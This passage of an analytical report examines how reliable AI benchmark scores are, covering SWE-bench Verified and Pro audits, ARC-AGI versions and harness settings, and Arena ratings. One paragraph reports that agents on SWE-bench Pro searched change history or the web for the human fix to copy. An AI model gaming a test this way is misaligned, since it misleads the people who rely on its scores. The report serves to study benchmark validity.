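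Maintainers do not always agree about which patches are good enough to merge. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human patches in the review, all merged by the projects years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

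On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also expressed the result as a time horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These time horizons are less certain than the gap in scores because most tasks in Verified are short and METR had to extrapolate.

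Some rejected patches did not fix the fault, and others broke different parts of the program. The tests should have caught both problems. But the maintainers also rejected many patches for poor code quality that unit tests do not measure, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's rules. METR also tried a softer standard that counted a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

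The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so part of the variation may reflect how strict each maintainer was.

The study gives much weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore doesn't give forecasters good reason to assume that the gap is widening.

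METR lists several limits:

- The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.
- The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches.
- METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.
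- The study covers three projects and one scaffold, and its newest model is from 2025.

For that last reason, subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake. A model that scores 95% on Verified may write better or worse code than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and the study can't show which.

### Why one audit found strict tests and the other lenient ones

METR's main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption using the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two organisations chose their samples differently and asked different questions.

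| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Failing patches for 27 issues, from a pilot and a later check |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Four maintainers of three projects |
| Question | Do the tests or the issue make the task unfair? | Would you merge this patch? |
| Result | 82 tasks unfair | One issue with a wrongly rejected patch |

OpenAI looked where strict tests were most likely, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. METR's 27 issues were not a random sample either, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

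What each study measured matters as much as which samples it used. METR counted a patch as wrongly rejected only if the task was unfair, the patch was correct, and the maintainer was willing to merge it. A model that scores 60% fails 200 of the 500 tasks, and at most 82 of those 200, or 41%, are unfair. If half of its patches for the unfair tasks are correct, and maintainers would merge half of the correct ones, then the tests have wrongly rejected about 10% of its failing patches. That would be two or three in a sample of 27, so finding only one could easily be chance.

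The same figures give a rough estimate of how far OpenAI's audit undermines METR's result. If 10% of this model's failing patches should have been accepted, its acceptance rate would rise by 4 points, or about 6 after METR's adjustment. The 6-point rise would close about a quarter of the 24-point gap.

Both organisations can be right, because Verified contains some tests that are too strict and others that are too lenient. Which problem matters more depends on the milestone. OpenAI's 82 tasks matter more if the milestone is fixing a described bug, because they make the benchmark understate that ability, while METR's study matters more if the milestone is writing code that a project could use without further work.

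### OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro and changes its mind

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Epoch AI still runs Verified but labels it "Flawed".

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set has 731 tasks, another 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale holds back the other 858. The human repairs are much larger than those in Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the code.

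Scale also tried to prevent unfair tests by having people rewrite each problem description, add a list of requirements and, where necessary, specify the names the solution should use. Such a list would have given agents the missing function name in the pylint task. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorised Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

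OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

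That estimate could be too low or too high. The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks the filter passed, so they may have missed some faults. But the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, and they could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Both may have made them more likely to find fault.

Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, with tests that depended on unstated details or descriptions that left out requirements. Other tasks had misleading instructions. Morph describes one such task, from the music server Navidrome, that a user reported to Scale in August 2026. The written requirement is to return an empty value, but the test expects "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. A fourth kind of fault has the opposite effect, because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass.

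### How a model could still score 80.3%

According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%.

Part of the answer is that tests that check too little do not lower the maximum score a model can reach. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all public tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. The table shows how many of the tasks broken in other ways a model would have to pass to reach that score, even if it solved everything else.

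| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not judged broken | 531 | 482 |
| Broken, tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if a model passes none of the third row | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Tasks from the third row needed for 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

A model therefore needs to pass 15% to 20% of the tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. That is plausible because tests that reject many correct solutions still accept some. A model can also guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code.

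Some agents also found the answers. CAIS saw agents search the project's change history for the later human fix, or look for the fixed version online. Morph reports that a user measured this in 21 of 100 Pro tasks in March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 with mini-swe-agent. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark. It is unknown how much copied fixes contributed to the 80.3% score, and some agents that copied a fix might have solved the task without it.

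Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark, audited Pro's grading in May 2026. According to Morph, Datacurve found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. Morph adds the two rates and concludes that the tests misgraded about a third of all attempts, but this is true only if both rates are shares of all attempts. If the 24% is a share of correct solutions, a model that always wrote correct code would score 76%, close to the ceilings in the table.

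Better models explain only part of the rise from 23.3%. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first tests, but Scale's leaderboard now lists it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Changes in test conditions could therefore account for up to a third of the 57-point rise.

Scores have kept rising. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, a score Anthropic reported in September 2026. If the score covers the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 96 of the 170 tasks in the agent review's third row, or at least 106 of the engineers' 180. A few lucky guesses would not explain that many passes. Either many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the model had information from outside the task.

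A milestone of 80% would count as reached on company-reported scores but not on Scale's own leaderboard, where the highest score is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But Scale runs the models in SWE-agent or mini-swe-agent rather than in the companies' own scaffolds, and its leaderboard does not include Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5, which have some of the highest company-reported scores.

### The revised version and its successors

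As of October 2026, Scale's SWE-Bench Pro page contained no response to OpenAI's audit and still ranked models on the 731 original tasks. Scale had by then released a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, which according to Morph came out on 22 September with 642 public tasks. In V2, agents work offline, so they can no longer fetch a fix from the internet, and their code is graded in a fresh copy of the environment.

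Scale reports that the human repairs pass the tests in all 642 V2 tasks, which rules out broken environments and tests that nobody can pass. But this check cannot reveal strict tests, because programmers wrote those tests to fit the human repair. The pylint task in Verified would also pass it. V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original, but OpenAI judged at least 200 of the original tasks to be broken. If V2 contains only tasks from the original set, at least 111 of those 200 are still in it, and its fairness depends on whether Scale repaired them.

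Running the tests on several solutions is a stronger check. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduces 100 tasks written by working engineers. Before nearly half of them were released, the grader had to correctly classify additional patches, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and ones designed to exploit it. This method can catch tests that are strict enough to reject a valid alternative or lenient enough to accept a lazy solution.

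Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) addresses METR's objection more directly. Open-source maintainers write the criteria, which cover the code's design as well as whether it works, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on FrontierCode and 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, compared with its reported 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because the newer benchmarks also use harder tasks and award partial credit.

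In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard for a benchmark already in use publish its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset. For GPT-5.2 on Verified, the second score would be about 88% by the rough calculation above, compared with the headline 80%. But the cleaner subset would still have faults. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that were too easy to pass.

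## ARC-AGI: a human-level score that depended on cost, model and version

Faulty tests caused much of the trouble with SWE-bench. ARC-AGI, a series of visual reasoning tests, began with puzzles that are much easier to grade, because an answer either matches the recorded grid or does not. Even so, it was hard to say whether OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on ARC-AGI. A preview of the model scored 87.5% in December 2024. Four months later, the released model scored 53% on the same puzzles and less than 3% on a new version of the test.

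### A puzzle about shapes

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grids might contain blue outlines on a black background, and the second grids might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow and the ones with gaps left empty. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell in the right colour.

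Solving the puzzles takes no schooling, only basic ideas such as what an object is and what "inside" means. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how well it performs one it has practised, so each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

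ARC Prize keeps public, semi-private and private sets of puzzles. The semi-private set has 100 unpublished puzzles for testing commercial models, so those puzzles do pass through the companies' servers. The private set is for competitions in which entries run offline. The grand prize requires an efficient, open-source system that scores 85% on the private set. An 85% score on another set isn't directly comparable, because ARC Prize had signs that the sets differed in difficulty for people.

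### What o3 scored and what it cost

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of the o3 preview at two computing budgets that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the released o3 model and gives the model's costs only for ARC-AGI-2. All the scores below come from semi-private sets.

| Model and setting | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle | As accurate as an average person? |
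|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 1 | 75.7% | $26 | Unclear |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 1 | 87.5% | $4,560 | Probably |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 1 | 41% | – | Probably not |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 1 | 53% | – | Probably not |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 2 | 1.9% | $1.22 | No |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 2.9% | $2.52 | No |

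The last column is partly guesswork, because ARC Prize's article on the preview gave no average human score for ARC-AGI-1. The average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and people presumably do better on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles take them about a tenth as long. If the ARC-AGI-1 average is above 60%, the released model would be below the average person, and a score of 75.7% could be above or below it.

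The preview falls short under other definitions of "human-level". If the term means solving every puzzle that people find straightforward, no row qualifies. Even with 1,024 attempts, the preview failed about 9% of the public puzzles, and ARC Prize considered those straightforward for people. If it means matching people at the same price, the preview also fails. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, while the cheaper setting cost five times that and the other about 900 times.

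The 87.5% score exceeded the 85% needed for the grand prize, but its standard error on 100 puzzles is about 3.3 points, so the margin could easily be luck. The preview was neither open-source nor cheap, and it had not run on the private set.

### A cost limit that depended on the price list

ARC Prize had argued for cost limits before o3 existed. In a September 2024 piece about OpenAI's earlier model o1, it pointed out that a model can gain accuracy by computing for longer, so a fair comparison has to include efficiency. Its public leaderboard accepted only runs that cost less than $10,000. The o3 preview's 75.7% run met that limit and took first place, but its 87.5% run cost too much to qualify.

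But OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate the price. In December 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the lower budget, or about $17 each. Data Phoenix reported that the estimate was around $200 per puzzle by March 2025, because ARC Prize had switched to the price of another model, o1-pro. At that rate, the 100 semi-private puzzles alone would have cost $20,000, twice the limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which lowered the estimate for those 100 puzzles to $2,680.

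The same answers would therefore have been within the limit, then over it, then within it again, with no change in the model. A limit on tokens would have been more stable, because the run used 33.5 million tokens whatever the price. But token counts are a poor way to compare different models, because larger models use more computation per token.

Cost mattered just as much on ARC-AGI-2. By ARC Prize's figures for December 2025, the best score was 24% for a system that cost $0.20 per puzzle, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20, and 54% at $30 for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. A milestone of 50% would have been reached with a limit of $30 and missed with a limit of $10. (The 24% comes from the private set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.)

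### Why the released model scored lower

As in the FrontierMath dispute, the preview and the released o3 were different models. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and users could not buy as much computing time as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview without that training, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall from 75.7% to 53%.

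ARC Prize also tested the released model at high reasoning effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, which looks close to the preview's scores. ARC Prize left this figure off the leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score by about 50 points, to about 30%.

### What the later versions changed

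ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. The table includes the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | Infer several rules and combine them | Learn a game without instructions |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Number of actions compared with people |
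| Human baseline | None in the o3 report | At least two people solved every puzzle | Median number of actions among people who finished the level |
| Best score | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids. Some puzzles require applying rules in sequence, and in others a shape stands for something else. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and at least two people solved each one within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore refers to the group's combined results. A model that scores 70% does better than the average person but still falls well short of the group.

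In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and sees what happens. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player has already learned. If people who finish a level typically need 40 actions, a model that also needs 40 gets full credit and one that needs 80 gets less. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking time doesn't affect the score. The score measures how much experience a model needs, and ARC Prize has to report the cost separately.

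The human baseline leaves out anyone who gave up on a level, so it is harder to match than the average player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model could therefore outperform the average tester with only half of the "human" score.

Version 1 may no longer separate the strongest models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, from Claude Fable 5 in June to GPT-6.2 in November, scored exactly 98.5%. They may all be failing the same puzzle, perhaps because it is faulty or ambiguous.

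### Which harness counts on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score was 0.51%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten other video games. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of a game's record once it grew past 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

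OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted settings of this kind. He ruled out any harness that its developers made for the benchmark or built with knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they were open to every customer and testers reported them along with the cost. He conceded that this would mean companies were running under different conditions.

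The article's headline comparison is still unsound, because it sets OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. With the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

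Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores. Its Standard harness treats all models alike and carries forward the notes each model selects. Its Provider Adapter uses the memory features offered by a model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes.

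*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the score. That is fair for the last 37 points, which appeared when only the harness and reasoning effort changed. But GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on what seem to be easier games. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, so most of the improvement between the two models must have come from the newer model itself.

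Higher spending doesn't explain Astra's higher score either. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while its 62.7% run cost $26,098. The o3 preview, by contrast, needed about 172 times as much computation to gain 12 points. Both Astra runs exceeded $10,000, the cost limit for a system according to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, but ARC Prize still announced both as record scores.

Which company leads now depends on the choice of harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores below. The adapter score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table. The table doesn't name the harness, but the score differs from the model's standard score.

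| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

As with the scaffolds on CORE-Bench, the standard score is better for ranking models, and the adapter score is better for judging the performance customers can get, because they can use the same memory features.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness built for the games. It had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored 99% in July, two months before Astra. By Chollet's rule this harness would probably not count, since its developers designed it around games of this kind. They also used a second model to rerun every game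 that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. They used only the public games, and ARC Prize verifies only scores from hidden test sets, so the 99% is not an official record. The result does show that models available in July could learn these games efficiently with enough help.

### The 85% prize, two years on

The grand prize shows how far apart two dates for the same milestone can be. By June 2026, a commercial model had passed the 85% threshold, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody had done so under the competition's rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the previous year's winning entry scored 24.03%.

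On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%, and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI grand prize. A forecast that 85% would be reached by the summer of 2026 was correct for commercial models but not for open-source systems running offline. The separate grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed, and the best competition entry on that benchmark scored 72.56%.

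### Does a harder version move the goal?

ARC Prize has twice introduced a new version on which the leading models scored close to zero after doing well on an older one. A sceptic can object that this changes the standard after models have met it. If solving unfamiliar puzzles was supposed to show general reasoning, a model that solves them has shown it, and the testers should say so before they look for something else it can't do. The objection is stronger because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so low scores at launch are partly a result of how the tasks are chosen.

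ARC Prize replies that each new version measures something the old one missed. It has some evidence that high scores on the first two versions overstate how well models handle novelty. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colour for each number, although its prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. This suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies' models have been trained, by accident or design, on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer new to them.

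ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022. Two weeks before it published o3's scores, it acknowledged that a large share of the version 1 puzzles carried little information about general intelligence, and it announced that ARC-AGI-2 would replace version 1 in 2025. These dates also suggest that it did not write version 2 in response to o3. When it published the scores, it repeated that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

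Still, the objection has some merit for version 2. The stated aim of ARC-AGI-2 was to measure how well AI reasoning handles more complex puzzles of the same static kind, which is closer to making the existing test harder than to testing a new ability. The released o3's score of 2.9% showed that its reasoning broke down on longer problems, but it did not invalidate the preview's results on the shorter ones.

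The case for version 3 is stronger. Completing grids does not show that a model can explore an unfamiliar place and work out what it is supposed to do there. ARC Prize had started on this version by December 2024, before version 2 was out. *ARC-AGI-3* also stated in advance that a system would beat the test if it matched people's action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, without having seen those games before.

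ARC Prize largely kept to that standard. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize accepted that the model had surpassed people by this measure. It also admitted that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It did not call Astra AGI, but it had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Its only rule change along the way, adding the adapter, made the test easier for the models.

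So the first three versions offer little evidence that ARC Prize withdrew a milestone once a model had reached it. The criticism applies better to people who say "human-level on ARC-AGI" without naming a version, because the release of a new version can make that claim false even if the models haven't changed.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that AGI would have arrived once nobody could create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend by that standard, because most people would find it difficult to invent something new. If ordinary people can't pass it either, a low score will not show that a model falls short of them.

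## Arena, Llama 4 and the question of which model is best

ARC-AGI scores a model against recorded grids or counts of human moves. Arena is a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. It measures only which answers its visitors prefer, because it has no answer key. Prediction markets nevertheless use it to settle which company has the best AI model. In April 2025, one version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on Arena, but the version Meta released ranked far lower.

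### From votes to ratings

The research group LMSYS opened Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has chosen. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of these votes. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it.

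Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each model a strength, and a model's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. The rating *R* is the logarithm of that strength on a scale borrowed from chess, which gives

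P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. It can therefore rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them.

If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Since 10^−0.05 is 0.891, A's chance of winning is 1/1.891, or about 53%. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance. On 22 November 2026, when Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes, 20 points separated first place from fifth. In 2025, Google advertised a 24-point jump for a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means voters would prefer the new version to the old one about 53 times in 100.

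Small leads take many votes to confirm. Telling a 20-point lead from chance takes about 1,200 direct votes between the two models, not counting ties. The 7-point lead between first and second place in November would take about 9,500. Rankings on smaller boards are much less certain. On one with 52,096 votes, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) put a Baidu model first with a rating of 1503, give or take 47, based on 179 votes. The model's true rank could have been anywhere from first to 38th.

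Arena ratings are also relative. A 20-point gap can separate two poor models or two excellent ones. A threshold such as 1500 does not correspond to any particular ability, so the only natural milestone on Arena is a place in the ranking.

### Two versions of Llama 4

When Meta announced Llama 4, it advertised the Arena rating of an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked far below the first once Arena had collected votes on it. Arena's November 2026 leaderboard ranks the released Maverick 260th, behind the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out almost a year earlier and is 236th.

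Meta said it had tried many custom variants and had optimised this one for conversation. Willison quotes a Meta executive who said that Arena and similar benchmarks often did not reflect how ordinary customers use models, and that many were "quite easily gameable". Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they revised their policy.

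In the o3 dispute, OpenAI changed the model between the announcement and the release. Meta had both versions of Maverick at the same time and advertised the rating of the one it did not release. The votes were probably sound, since visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, but they provided little information about the model that developers could use.

### Private tests and unequal data

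Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem went beyond Llama 4. The researchers analysed 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the results they wanted. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 such models in the month before Llama 4 came out. (The abstract of the conference version attributes them to "one provider".) Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

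Choosing the highest-rated of many variants inflates the rating even if all of them are equally good, because the winner probably benefited from chance. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 27 equally good variants would be rated about two standard errors too high on average, or roughly 13 points. In its reply, Arena estimated a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain fades as new votes come in, and that a figure of over 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

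Arena was right about luck, but luck is only part of the effect. Some variants may also suit Arena's voters better than others, and new votes do not remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only if the developer releases the winning variant and has customers who want the same things as Arena's voters. Meta did not release the winning variant of Llama 4.

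The researchers' other main complaint was about data. Each vote gives a developer a real prompt and a verdict, which it can use to train later models. By their estimates, OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8%, whereas Arena's own statistics put them at 40.9%. These figures hardly conflict, because the paper's two groups of open models together received 38.6%.

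Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days, models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit developer Allen AI. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because this gives visitors a better experience.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not measure a gain on the public leaderboard. But the questions resemble those that Arena's visitors ask, so some gain on the leaderboard is likely.

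Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model's strength is constant. If visitors start asking harder questions after a model is retired, its old votes no longer show how it would do against newer models.

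### What Arena changed

The researchers asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit each developer to a stated number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena agreed to neither in its reply. It said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules in March 2024. It did agree to mark retired models clearly.

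Arena also promised to label a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a broader rule introduced that September makes the score of any model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. In July 2025, Arena had also started giving less weight to votes between models that appear often. This makes the ratings fairer to rarely shown models, but does not give their developers more data.

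The new label deals with scores that are high by chance. It would not have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, because the experimental version could have kept its high rating however many people voted. Preventing that confusion requires checking that the model on the leaderboard is the one the public can use. Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, but that rule was not enough in the case of Llama 4.

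### Style control

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with headings, bold text and lists. Arena's style control estimates how much these features help and removes their effect from the ratings. It adds a term *s* to the formula, the number of points that A gains from the length and formatting of its answer:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B + *s*)/400)).

The program estimates the ratings and the value of each style feature together, using all the votes. Suppose an invented model, Essayist, wins 53% of its votes against another, Telegraph, which gives it a 20-point lead without style control. If Essayist's longer and more elaborate answers are worth 30 points, style control puts Telegraph ahead by 10, meaning Telegraph would win about 51% of the votes if both wrote in the same style.

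The operators saw such reversals when they introduced the method in August 2024. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Neither setting is simply correct, because a long answer may win by looking thorough or by containing something useful, and a formula that counts words and headings cannot fully separate the two. Style control also does not adjust for qualities such as flattery and a friendly tone. When Google announced its 24-point gain, it said the new Gemini 2.5 Pro had better-formatted responses, but it did not say how much of the gain came from formatting.

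The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena turned style control off by default on its web search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it used the technique behind style control to adjust for two other biases. Voters tended to prefer the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Both biases appeared in a new kind of vote, in which Arena interrupts an ordinary chat to offer two answers.

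### How the markets settle

Traders could bet on two nearly identical questions about which company would lead at the end of June 2026. According to Accrue, a site that lists prediction markets, the winner of each would be the company with the highest-rated model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June. *Which company has best AI model end of June?* used the ratings with style control off, while *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used Arena's default, with style control on. The two markets could therefore have had different winners, each correct under its own market's rules.

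If two models tied for first place, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win. Ties are plausible because the leaderboard shows ratings as whole numbers. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points, just below the top two. If they had been tied for first, Google would have won the market.

The rules don't account for chance either, so a one-point lead is enough to win. In November, Google's best model was 15 points ahead of the best model from any other company, so voters would prefer it about 52% of the time. A trader could be nearly certain that Google would win the market and still think its model was barely better.

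Changes to Arena's methods can also affect the result. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from interrupted chats. It said it would add older votes of this kind over the following month and that scores might shift slightly. Traders who bet on the June markets in April were therefore exposed to a change that Arena had not yet announced.

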